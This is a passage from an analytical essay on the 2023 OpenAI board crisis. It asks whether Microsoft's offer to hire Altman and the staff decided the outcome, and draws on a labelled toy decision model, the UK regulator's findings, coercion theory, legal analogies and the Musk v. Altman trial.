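Microsoft's haste in backing Altman would matter less if the directors would have lost anyway. People who take a third position in the dispute think they would have, and that the main fault lay in OpenAI's design, which gave the directors the authority to dismiss a chief executive but no money of their own, no hold on the staff's loyalty and no good way to explain themselves. Testing this position requires working out what would have happened if Microsoft had never made the hiring offer.

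### Authority without the means to use it

Toner and McCauley came close to this position in a May 2024 Economist article, "AI firms mustn't govern themselves". According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, they argued that private companies could not be trusted to govern themselves in the public interest, using their own experience on OpenAI's board as the main example. Both had an incentive to blame the structure rather than their handling of the dismissal, but legal scholars with no such stake have reached similar conclusions.

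*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the fullest legal version of this argument, calling OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders". Ordinary employees worry about layoffs and ordinary suppliers about unpaid bills, so both tend to want a cautious company. Superstakeholders have a large share in future profits, which gives them an owner's appetite for risk. Unlike most owners, they can also stop the company from working by withdrawing their labour or their machines. OpenAI created this problem by paying for scarce researchers and computing partly in equity, because it could not afford to pay entirely in cash.

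That equity was worth a great deal. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between one employee share sale and the next, which closed in February 2024. During the crisis, outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Employees therefore stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI failed, whether or not anyone offered them a job.

The board was also in a weak position financially. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter of Microsoft acknowledged at trial that the company had at one point contributed 98 per cent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity. He said Microsoft had never used its veto over major transactions. Still, directors who wanted to reassure frightened staff with a retention bonus would have had to find the money, and most of OpenAI's funding had come from Microsoft.

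Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, wrote in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that Microsoft, which had no formal say in OpenAI, could simply hire Altman. Matteo Gatti, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, summarises the point as "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Better bylaws could not have closed this gap, because the directors controlled a legal entity and much of its value lay in people who could leave. Tallarita also thought that a company that really did rule out the pursuit of profit would lose investors to rivals that left the question vague. If he is right, OpenAI could not have raised $13 billion with a much stronger board.

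These points make a serious argument. Without Microsoft, the directors could neither train models nor pay the staff to stay, and they could not describe their evidence without exposing Murati. Almost any dismissal of a popular chief executive would have caused the same revolt, and if Microsoft had not offered the staff jobs, someone else would have.

A small parallel comes from the same period at IZA, a German economics research institute. After losing its main funding source, IZA decided to merge with a smaller institute, briq, and to put briq's head, Armin Falk, in charge. Hundreds of IZA's affiliates threatened to quit, and Falk withdrew, as *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* recounts. They made this threat without an offer from a company as wealthy as Microsoft. However, they were outside affiliates, not employees, so they would have lost little by leaving. The case supports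 the idea that formal power gives way when people can quit without losing much, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's staff would have lost by quitting without Microsoft's offer.

### Was the design bound to fail?

Nonprofit control of a business does not usually lead to a crisis like OpenAI's. Hwang and Lund (2025), two law professors, found "prolonged economic success" among companies under nonprofit control, such as Hershey and IKEA. They conclude that managers can run a company well without answering to shareholders.

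Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reply that most such companies have missions that fit well with making money. They know of only three that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed directors whose mission clashed sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever faced years of litigation and boycotts as a result, and eventually gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel.

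Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors and damaged their own mission, since Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other researchers known for caring about safety eventually left. Most critics of OpenAI's design think its board was too weak to resist commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter think it was also too insulated, because directors who answer to nobody can act recklessly. They doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

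Fried and Reiter are probably right about that, but a board accountable to investors would not have been much of a safety check either. They also generalise from only two cases, and they thank Larry Summers, who joined the new board, for comments. A more serious problem is that their evidence of failure includes the reaction to the dismissal. The dismissal backfired partly because the staff had somewhere else to work, so the result cannot prove that Microsoft's help made no difference.

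The same difficulty affects the rest of this scholarship. *Amoral Drift* counts Microsoft among the forces that beat the board, and attributes the threat to OpenAI's existence to employees and big technology companies "working in concert". Tallarita's gap does damage only when someone uses it, so it may explain the board's defeat without showing that the board would have lost without Microsoft's offer. Blaming the design also does not fully clear Microsoft, because Microsoft had negotiated the exclusive computing contract that made the directors so dependent on it.

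Some of the board's weakness came from choices that no bylaw required, rather than from its design. Field and Lopatto reported from Toner's testimony that the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to tell his side and did not look at their personnel files. The directors also chose an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. A chapter in *Amoral Drift* speculates that the nonprofit's directors misjudged the staff because they were far removed from daily work. But Sutskever, who worked among OpenAI's researchers every day, said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

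Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, call for a mandatory AI safety committee at board level. Such a committee might have given the directors a record to show Microsoft or the staff, though it could not have matched Microsoft's offer to employ the staff. *Amoral Drift* proposes tying employees' equity to safety goals, so that a lab's staff would lose money if its safety record got worse. That might have won the directors more sympathy in a dispute about a dangerous model, but it would have helped less in a dispute about whether Altman told the truth.

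### How much trouble the board was in before Sunday night

Late on Sunday 19 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. If the directors were already losing, the weak-design position gains a good deal of support.

Resignations had begun on Friday, and OpenAI's executives were in open revolt. Jason Kwon told the directors that they were violating their duties and that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die". Fried and Reiter place this exchange before Shear's appointment. Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. He said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that in this case it "definitely" would not.

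Murati seems to have feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She tried to rehire Altman while she was interim chief executive, and she signed the staff letter after the directors replaced her. She signed it after Microsoft's announcement, so her signature is weak evidence of what she would have done without Microsoft's offer. Her attempt to rehire Altman is better evidence, partly because it came before the announcement. She had also supplied much of the case against him, and the directors had just given her his job, so she is unlikely to have wanted him back unless she thought the alternative was worse.

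The directors were worried enough to discuss a merger with Anthropic over the weekend, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever dated the proposal to Saturday, or Sunday at the latest, and did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered a call on which Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive. She testified that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto.

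The talks ended almost as soon as they began, and Sutskever could not say what the obstacles were. Microsoft may have been one, because the 2019 terms let it block a merger of the for-profit company. If those terms still applied, the directors could not have completed the deal without Microsoft's consent. This fits the weak-design position well, since the directors' boldest alternative to Altman may have depended on the partner they had just angered.

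But the merger talks can also be read as a sign that the directors cared less about keeping OpenAI independent than about who would develop the technology, and under what oversight. They were willing to consider handing the company to a competitor. On this reading, a threat to destroy OpenAI had less force against them than it would have had against an ordinary board.

The four remaining directors did not give in that weekend. On Sunday, after two days of pressure from executives, investors and Microsoft, they hired Shear and told employees in a memo that the board "firmly stands by its decision". They called the dismissal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Two days later they agreed to reinstate Altman.

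### What changed the directors' minds

Microsoft's public offer, the staff letter and Sutskever's change of mind all came within those two days. Sutskever's account explains less than it seems to. He testified that he voted for Altman's return because he feared for OpenAI, and WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* quotes him in its headline as saying "I didn't want it to be destroyed". He said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about his equity at the time, though his stake is now worth about $7 billion and one might suspect him of protecting it.

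Sutskever could not have brought Altman back by himself. Four directors remained after the dismissal, and under a simple-majority rule three of them had to agree. That meant at least two of the three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, had to change their minds, so their reasons matter more than Sutskever's in judging whether Microsoft's offer decided the outcome.

Toner's testimony is the best evidence on whether the offer was decisive. Luciano-Adams reported that she said the hiring offer "changed the calculus for us" about the mission and made the staff's threats more credible. Toner was looking back after two and a half years, and she may prefer to think that outside pressure defeated her. In the published accounts, she did not say that the directors would have held firm if Microsoft had not intervened. But she was one of the few people who knew what the outside directors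 were weighing, and her use of "us" suggests that the offer affected more than her own thinking.

In her testimony, she mentioned two effects of Microsoft's offer. First, it made employees more likely to leave by reducing the financial loss they would face, since Microsoft was prepared to spend an average of about $32 million on each of them. Second, it changed what would happen if they left. If OpenAI had collapsed and its staff had scattered, the organisation that the directors thought Altman was leading badly would have ceased to exist. If the staff had all moved to Microsoft, Altman would have led much the same team, on the same machines, with no nonprofit board above him.

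### A worked example

Some invented numbers show why the second effect could matter even if the first did not. They are an illustration only, because nobody has published how the directors ranked the possible outcomes. Suppose they gave these values to the four ways the crisis could end:

- OpenAI stays intact under a new chief executive: 100
- the directors reinstate Altman: 50
- OpenAI collapses and its staff disperse: 40
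- OpenAI collapses and its staff move to Microsoft: 10

If the directors hold firm, OpenAI either survives under a new chief, which is worth 100, or collapses. If *p* is the chance of collapse and *C* is the value of a collapse, holding firm is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) + *C* × *p* on average. Reinstating Altman is worth 50, so the directors should hold firm if *p* is below 50 ÷ (100 − *C*). If the staff would disperse after a collapse, *C* is 40 and the limit is 50 ÷ 60, or about 83 per cent. If they would move to Microsoft, *C* is 10 and the limit is 50 ÷ 90, or about 56 per cent.

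| Chance of collapse | Value of holding firm if staff disperse | Value of holding firm if staff join Microsoft | Best choice for the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76 | 64 | Hold firm in both cases |
| 60% | 64 | 46 | Hold firm only if staff would disperse |
| 90% | 46 | 19 | Reinstate Altman in both cases |

The middle row matters most. At a 60 per cent chance of collapse, the directors should give in once the staff can get jobs at Microsoft, even if the offer has not persuaded anyone else to leave. In practice it probably did persuade some. If the offer also raised the chance of collapse from 40 to 70 per cent, the value of holding firm would fall from 76 to 37.

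Anyone who says the board would have lost anyway is claiming that it was already in the bottom row. That is possible, but the directors hired Shear on Sunday, and they would hardly have done so if they had thought collapse was nearly certain. They may have been too optimistic. Even without Microsoft's offer, they might have received a letter from hundreds of employees on Monday and realised the odds were far worse than they had supposed.

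Toner's remark that the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission suggests that she may have ranked the outcomes differently. If a director valued dispersal at 60, above reinstatement, no threat of dispersal could justify giving in, because even certain dispersal would be better than having Altman back. If the same director valued a move to Microsoft at 10, the threat of that move would bring the limit back to 56 per cent. Microsoft's offer would therefore have been decisive for this director, since resignations alone, however many, could not have justified reinstating him.

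The example depends heavily on the gap between 40 for dispersal and 10 for the move to Microsoft, which a reasonable person could dispute. At Microsoft, the team could have resumed work quickly, with no charity's directors to answer to and no AGI limit on what its employer could sell. But Microsoft is a large public company with a reputation to protect and its own safety reviews. Dispersal might not have been safe either, since it could have made racing worse by producing several well-funded rivals, each with some of OpenAI's best researchers. If the directors had valued the move to Microsoft at 35, their limit would have been 77 per cent, not far below the 83 per cent for dispersal.

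In the settlement, the directors obtained an investigation, kept Altman off the new board for the time being and left D'Angelo in his seat. If those concessions raised the value of reinstatement from 50 to 60, the limits fall to 67 per cent with dispersal and 44 per cent with Microsoft. The directors may have agreed partly because these terms were better than Sunday's offer, and not only because of pressure.

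### Who else could have taken the staff

The gap also depends on where people would have gone. The most likely alternative was a company of Altman's own. Field and Lopatto reported that Nadella told the jury the crisis started with people leaving and turned into "talking about creating a new company", which he found "obviously very concerning". Altman was better placed than almost anyone to raise money for one, and the venture investors who wanted him back at OpenAI might well have backed him elsewhere. Such a company would have had no nonprofit board unless he chose to create one, so from the directors' point of view it could have been nearly as bad as Microsoft.

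Starting a new company would have been much slower, though. Altman could not lawfully have taken OpenAI's models or code, and he would have needed chips when they were scarce. Employees would have had to exchange valuable OpenAI equity for shares in a startup. Google had the chips and the money, and Salesforce was recruiting publicly, but neither could offer hundreds of people their old work under their old boss. These employers could probably have hired enough of OpenAI's leading researchers to cripple it, but it is much less likely that nearly the whole staff would have threatened to leave together within three days.

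Without Microsoft's offer, the crisis would most likely have been longer and messier. Altman might well have returned anyway, because the executives, the investors and most of the staff wanted him. But the directors would have had more time to explain themselves, and they could have kept their decision and run a much smaller OpenAI. The weak-design position is right that the board was in deep trouble before Microsoft announced anything, but it is less convincing when it claims that the result was already settled. Losing many employees did not have to mean losing the power to choose a chief executive, and Microsoft's offer did a lot to make one lead to the other.

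Some of the evidence from before Sunday night also reflects Microsoft's influence, because Smith's message on Saturday evening had already given Altman a fallback for Sunday's talks. Only the events of Friday and early Saturday, when the first researchers resigned and the executives turned against the board, clearly came before any promise from Microsoft.

### The British regulator's findings

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same events with access to internal documents from both companies, many of them still private. It set out its conclusions in its March 2025 decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc*.

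UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest. A move from one level to a higher one can count as a merger, even if no shares change hands. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it was too late for the CMA to review that. The remaining issue was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

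The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's return, because Microsoft's "potentially important role" in securing that return suggested that its control over OpenAI might have increased. Officials were concerned that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could restrict competitors' access to the best AI models.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the crisis. It found that Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft and that the directors had not consulted the company. It also found that Microsoft had actively supported Altman by temporarily hiring him and offering jobs to the staff. Without this support, it said, he "may not have been reinstated". But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the letter, and Altman and his executives dealt directly with the directors. Microsoft gave its views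 on the new board only through Altman, and the CMA did not think those views were decisive.

Nadella complained that the directors would not explain themselves, but the CMA found only a "very limited number" of direct contacts during the crisis, all between one Microsoft executive and one director. That finding fits what Nadella told Swisher at the time, that he had not really engaged with the board, better than it fits his trial testimony.

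The CMA found more broadly that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. The influence came from its money, its computing and its rights over OpenAI's technology. In the first half of 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made decisions that did not suit Microsoft. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included other investors, and in January 2025 it won more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. The CMA therefore did not believe that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's commercial policy, and it closed the case for lack of jurisdiction. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

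According to the decision, Microsoft could have appointed a director to the nonprofit's board under the 2019 and 2021 agreements. It never did, and the 2023 agreement did not include that right. Microsoft had therefore passed up a vote on the board that dismissed Altman. Less than a year later, it discussed the board's new members by text message.

Microsoft's defenders can fairly cite the CMA's view that Microsoft did not drive events. The CMA's finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy gives them weaker support. That finding concerned early 2025 and relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing, none of which had happened by November 2023. A company also does not need control over a partner's general policy to help defeat one decision, since material influence may be enough.

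The CMA also understated Microsoft's part by treating the staff letter as a separate source of pressure. The employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft, and they cited its assurance that there would be jobs for all of them. The morning after the letter appeared, Kevin Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come. Without that assurance, the staff might still have written an angry letter, but the directors would have had more reason to doubt that the staff would leave.

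## Whether a job offer can be wrongful pressure

Even if Microsoft's job offer was decisive in the directors' defeat, it may not have wronged them. Companies often upset one another's plans by hiring good people. Philosophers usually ask whether one party coerced another in such cases, and most hold that threats can coerce and offers cannot. Microsoft's move is hard to classify this way because it was an offer to OpenAI's staff but may have been a threat to its board.

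### Threats and offers

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives his conditions in simplified form. A coercer stops a target from doing something if and only if:

1. the coercer aims to stop the target from doing it;
2. the coercer communicates a claim to the target;
3. according to that claim, the coercer will respond in a way that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it;
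4. the target finds the claim credible;
5. the target does not do it;
6. part of the target's reason is to make the response less likely.

Many ordinary bargains have much the same structure. A travel agent who supplies holidays only to customers who pay also attaches a consequence to not paying. To separate threats from offers, we need a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise be in. Refusing a threat leaves her worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. A robber who promises to hurt a passer-by if she keeps her purse is making a threat, because she could normally keep it and come to no harm. The travel agent is making an offer, because a customer who keeps her money goes without a holiday, as she would have done anyway.

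Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day agrees to spare him if he performs some task. This is plainly a threat, even though it improves on what usually happens, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the target prefers. This gives the right answer for the slave but seems too generous to the target in other cases. If a neighbour has let you park in his drive for free for years and now asks for rent, you would prefer free parking as the baseline. His request would then count as a threat, even though he never owed you the space.

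In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than she ought to be, often because the proposer would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out that Wertheimer accepted that different disputes may call for different baselines for judging whether the target is worse off.

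### One proposal, two audiences

To the staff, Microsoft's proposal was an offer. An employee who ignored it kept her job and her equity at OpenAI. If enough of her colleagues had accepted, that equity would have become nearly worthless, so she might have felt she had to follow them. But her colleagues were entitled to leave, and Microsoft did not threaten anyone who stayed.

Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) is the best-known defence of this view. In one illustration, an employer prevents anyone on an island from building a boat, then offers a destitute person there a pittance to work. Zimmerman would compare the offer with what the worker could have had without that interference. Microsoft didn't block the alternatives open to OpenAI's employees, who could stay where they were or go to Google or Salesforce.

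For the board, the same proposal added a downside to keeping its decision. Even so, Nozick's conditions fit the staff letter much better than Microsoft's announcement. The employees wanted to stop the directors from keeping Altman out, and told them what might happen if they did. Nadella's announcement contained no such warning, and the released messages do not show him telling the directors that Microsoft would take their staff unless they reinstated Altman. Microsoft made the employees' threat more credible, as Toner testified. That can be as effective as making a threat, but it is a different act.

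By Wertheimer's test, the letter itself was probably not coercive. Employees are entitled to resign, so a board whose staff quit is no worse off than it has a right to be. If the employees did not coerce the board, Microsoft cannot have been their accomplice in coercing it.

A critic could say that Microsoft was also telling the directors it would employ their staff if they kept to their decision. That is a threat when judged against what usually happens, because a lab's main partner does not normally offer jobs to the lab's entire workforce. It is less clearly a threat when judged against what Microsoft owed the board. Microsoft is not known to have promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff, or to have withheld any computing or money it owed. If its obligations went no further, the directors had no complaint, but if it also had a duty of good faith not to subvert oversight it had accepted,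 they could expect more restraint than they got.

The theory of coercion therefore cannot settle the dispute, because calling the offer coercive assumes that Microsoft had this duty, and calling it "only an offer" usually assumes that it did not.

Critics would also have to show that the directors had no reasonable choice. Sutskever thought holding firm would destroy OpenAI, but the directors could have tried to carry on with a much smaller organisation. Toner had said that even OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who could seriously consider that outcome were freer to refuse than most people facing a threat.

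Joan McGregor's theory is more favourable to the critics because it does not rely on baselines. She holds that the stronger party in a market coerces the weaker one when it uses its superior bargaining power, the weaker party depends on it, and it can influence whether the weaker party suffers a serious evil. OpenAI did depend on Microsoft, and Microsoft could make it easier or harder for the staff to leave. But McGregor's examples of serious evils are losses of life, health or security, and losing a company's workforce is a different sort of harm. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, so its bargaining power was less one-sided than her theory seems to require.

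### Wronging someone without coercing anyone

Microsoft's defenders can appeal to Mitchell Berman, who argues that a coercive threat is wrong when it would be wrong to carry it out. Hiring willing people is not normally wrong, so on his view it would not have been wrong for Microsoft to tell the board that it would hire them.

Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that this explanation is inadequate. He compares a credible bluff, in which someone threatens harm he does not intend to do, with a deliberately false warning about harm from another source. The bluff is likely to be worse, and wrong in a different way, although neither speaker carries out the harm. Blackmail raises a similar doubt about Berman's principle. A journalist may publish a true story about a politician or drop it, but may not charge the politician for dropping it. These arguments would count against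 Microsoft only if it had made a demand of the board, and Nadella denied that it had.

An offer can wrong a third party without threatening anyone, though. Suppose a company facing a lawsuit pays the other side's main witness to spend the month of the trial abroad. The witness is delighted, but the company has wronged the other side by depriving it of evidence it was entitled to.

A job offer can also be wrongful without being coercive. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an English court held that a theatre manager could sue a rival for luring away Johanna Wagner, a singer who had contracted to perform only for the first manager. The rival had not coerced her, since she was free to turn down his better-paid engagement, but he had acted wrongfully by persuading her to break her contract.

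OpenAI's staff could probably quit whenever they liked, as most Californian employees can. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), California's Supreme Court held that an employer who loses workers who can quit at any time can recover damages from the recruiter only if the recruiter did something independently wrongful. The defendants were lawyers who had left a firm, taken several employees with them and destroyed computer files when they left. Nothing known about Microsoft's offer resembles that conduct. The directors' complaint is therefore mainly moral, and they have to explain how Microsoft differed from an ordinary recruiter.

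### A strike fund, a recruiter and a bidder

A union's strike fund pays members who refuse to work, so that they can hold out for longer. The fund makes their threat credible, much as Microsoft's offer did for OpenAI's staff, and it is openly meant to make the employer give way. Few people think this wrongs the employer. But strike pay is usually well below normal wages, so strikers still lose income, and they expect to return to work. Microsoft, by contrast, was prepared to match what OpenAI's employees stood to lose. People would also be more suspicious of a strike fund if the money came from a customer that planned to hire the strikers.

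Recruiting a rival's staff is usually just hard competition, even if the recruiter picks a week when the rival is in turmoil. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI after an engineer, Xuechen Li, left xAI. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI did not argue that hiring an engineer was itself theft. The rule against inducing recruits to misappropriate trade secrets would probably have protected OpenAI less against Microsoft than against other recruiters, because Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

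In the third case, a company needs a regulator's approval for a takeover and hires half the officials examining the bid. Each official freely accepts a better-paid job. The regulator loses people who know the case, and those who remain may wonder whether leniency would earn them a job too. Governments take this danger seriously. In January 2003 Boeing hired Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who had discussed the job while negotiating a contract with Boeing for tanker aircraft. She and Boeing's finance chief went to prison.

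| Case | Is the purpose to apply pressure? | Timing | Does the payer have a conflict of interest? | Target's public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike fund | Yes, openly | During the dispute | Usually not, since the fund serves the workers | Usually none |
| Rival's recruitment | Usually not | Any time | Commercial rivalry only | Usually none |
| Bidder hiring a regulator's staff | Perhaps | During the inquiry | Yes, the regulator is judging its bid | Strong, set by law |
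| Microsoft's hiring offer | Disputed | While the board could still reverse its decision | Yes, the board's powers affected its licence and partnership | Real but weaker, as a self-appointed charity board |

The hiring can be wrong without a bad purpose. If the bidder had no wish to harm the inquiry and simply needed good economists, it still should have waited. The strike fund is acceptable even though its purpose is to apply pressure. Microsoft's purpose is the hardest fact to prove, but a critic does not need to prove it to show that the offer was wrong.

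Timing and conflict of interest matter more. If the bidder had hired the officials a year after the decision, the objection would be much weaker. If a hospital with no stake in the takeover had hired them halfway through, the regulator would be annoyed but not wronged. The bidder's conduct is more serious because the regulator serves the public, which loses an impartial inquiry. If the bidder had instead hired away a private seller's negotiating team, that would have been sharp practice, and the seller would have been the main victim.

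Microsoft resembled the bidder in its timing and its conflict of interest, and to some extent in the public role of the body it weakened. But some differences favour Microsoft. The directors were not judging Microsoft when they dismissed Altman, and most of the people it offered to hire worked for the company the board oversaw, not for the board itself. Some of them had also resigned before Microsoft promised anything, and a bidder that hired officials who had already quit in protest would deserve much less blame.

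Those differences largely excuse the offer to Altman, Brockman and the researchers who left on the first night, but they do less to excuse the assurance of jobs for every OpenAI employee. Taken literally, that assurance covered even Sutskever, who was an employee and one of the four remaining directors. There is no evidence that the prospect of a Microsoft job affected his vote, but a regulator would not let an official keep voting on a matter while holding a job offer from a company with a stake in the result.

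### What the judge sent to trial

American courts have not decided whether Microsoft's offer was wrongful, even though Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's suit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's order of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw reproduces as *Musk v. Altman*, dealt with three claims against Microsoft.

The first was that Microsoft had interfered with a contract that Musk said he had with OpenAI. This resembles the complaint in *Lumley v Gye*, but the contract had nothing to do with the employment of OpenAI's staff. Musk had dropped his claim that OpenAI broke an implied contract, in order to pursue unjust enrichment instead. The judge dismissed the interference claim, which Musk conceded depended on the one he had dropped. She also dismissed a separate claim of unjust enrichment against Microsoft, because Musk had no evidence of a contract-like relationship with the company. He could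 still seek the same money as a remedy if he won on the third claim.

That claim was that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty, and the judge let it go to trial. Under the test she took from a 2005 California case, *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, a defendant is liable if it knows that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The defendant must have actual knowledge of the specific wrong, though a plaintiff may use circumstantial evidence to prove that knowledge.

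Microsoft contested only the question of knowledge. The judge cited several pieces of evidence against it:

- In 2018, after seeing Altman's plans for a commercial venture, Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".
- Notes from the October 2020 meeting with the "effectively owning" remark also recorded Nadella's view that Microsoft should think through Musk's perspective.
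- Microsoft's executives knew about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, Musk's donations and Altman's 2022 restructuring plan.

Microsoft pointed out that no witness had said that anyone told it about duties to Musk, and that its agreements with OpenAI mentioned none. The judge thought this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not defeat it. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she was deciding only that the dispute should go to trial.

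The assistance she meant was Microsoft's money. She found a genuine dispute over whether Microsoft knew that its investments had contributed to an alleged breach of duties to OpenAI's donors. Her reasoning does not mention the board crisis or the hiring offer. The claim also did not concern any duty that Microsoft itself owed to the board, and OpenAI, whose directors Microsoft is accused of overriding, was one of the alleged wrongdoers.

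The events of November 2023 would be hard to fit into the same test. Someone would first have to identify a person who breached a fiduciary duty with Microsoft's help. Altman is the obvious candidate, but he was no longer a director or the chief executive when Smith promised him support. OpenAI's remaining executives did have duties, but they could plausibly say they were trying to save the organisation. Microsoft would also have had to know that these executives were doing wrong, even though they were telling everyone that the directors were at fault.

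### The verdict and the promised appeal

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that they therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. SFist (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the jury rejected the Microsoft claim, also as too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit on the verdict form, which supports Law360's account.

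The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claim against Microsoft along with the others. Local News Matters (2026) explains that the aiding claim could not stand without the claim that OpenAI had committed a breach. Microsoft is therefore not liable on Musk's claim, but there was no finding about what it knew or did.

The dates confirm that the hiring offer was not the wrong on trial. Musk sued in August 2024. His claim for breach of charitable trust had a three-year time limit, so it was late only if he knew or should have known of the alleged wrong before August 2021. His unjust enrichment claim had a two-year limit, so the cutoff was August 2022. Microsoft made the offer in November 2023, less than nine months before he sued, so a claim based on it could not have been late.

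Law360 reports that Musk's lawyers did bring up the crisis, citing the dismissal and Microsoft's part in reversing it as further evidence that OpenAI's executives were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026), says the defence focused on Musk's donations: his own tweets showed that he had known about OpenAI's change of direction for years, and Nadella testified that the gifts had come without conditions. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, saying that a trial about harm from AI might come one day, but "that is not this trial". The jury therefore lacked the evidence to decide whether the old board had been acting as a safety check.

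OpenAI also raised a defence that the jurors did not reach. It argued that Musk had "unclean hands", meaning that his own misconduct should bar him from relief, because he had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival. On this argument, recruitment can be part of a wrong if the recruiter's other aims are bad enough. A critic of Microsoft could argue the same, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to employ OpenAI's entire staff.

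Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is not clear whether he has done so. The Decoder's headline describes him as appealing, but its article mentions only his intention. In July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal, but in the separate case about the engineer. Federal appeals also normally have to wait for a final judgment on every claim, unless the judge permits an earlier one. The second phase of Musk's suit, which includes antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still unresolved when the jury gave its verdict.

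A successful appeal on the time limit would revive the dispute over Microsoft's investments but would not start one over the hiring offer. The antitrust claims concern competition, as did the British regulator's inquiry into control. Anyone who wanted a court to judge the offer would probably need a new lawsuit, and might already be too late. If a three-year limit applied and ran from Nadella's public announcement, it expired in November 2026. A claimant could try to argue for a later start, because the texts in which Microsoft promised Altman its support became public only in 2026.

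## What the episode implies for blame if a lab later races

The directors who lost in November 2023 had the authority to slow OpenAI down. If OpenAI later races and releases a model that does serious harm, people will ask whether Microsoft shares the blame, because it helped defeat those directors. Nobody has traced a disaster to the change of board, so the question is still partly hypothetical. There are three main answers:

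- Whoever removes a safeguard shares the blame for the foreseeable harms it would have prevented.
- Later free choices by OpenAI's leaders, its new board and its rivals break the link between Microsoft and the harm.
- Microsoft has lost an excuse. Having helped defeat the board, it cannot plead that restraint was the board's job.

### An unlocked door

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the English Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable, because theft is what a locked door is meant to prevent.

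Microsoft's critics can make the same kind of argument. A launch rushed for commercial reasons is the kind of harm OpenAI's board was meant to prevent, and Microsoft knew that when it invested. Microsoft could also foresee that a chief executive who had survived a dismissal would be harder to restrain.

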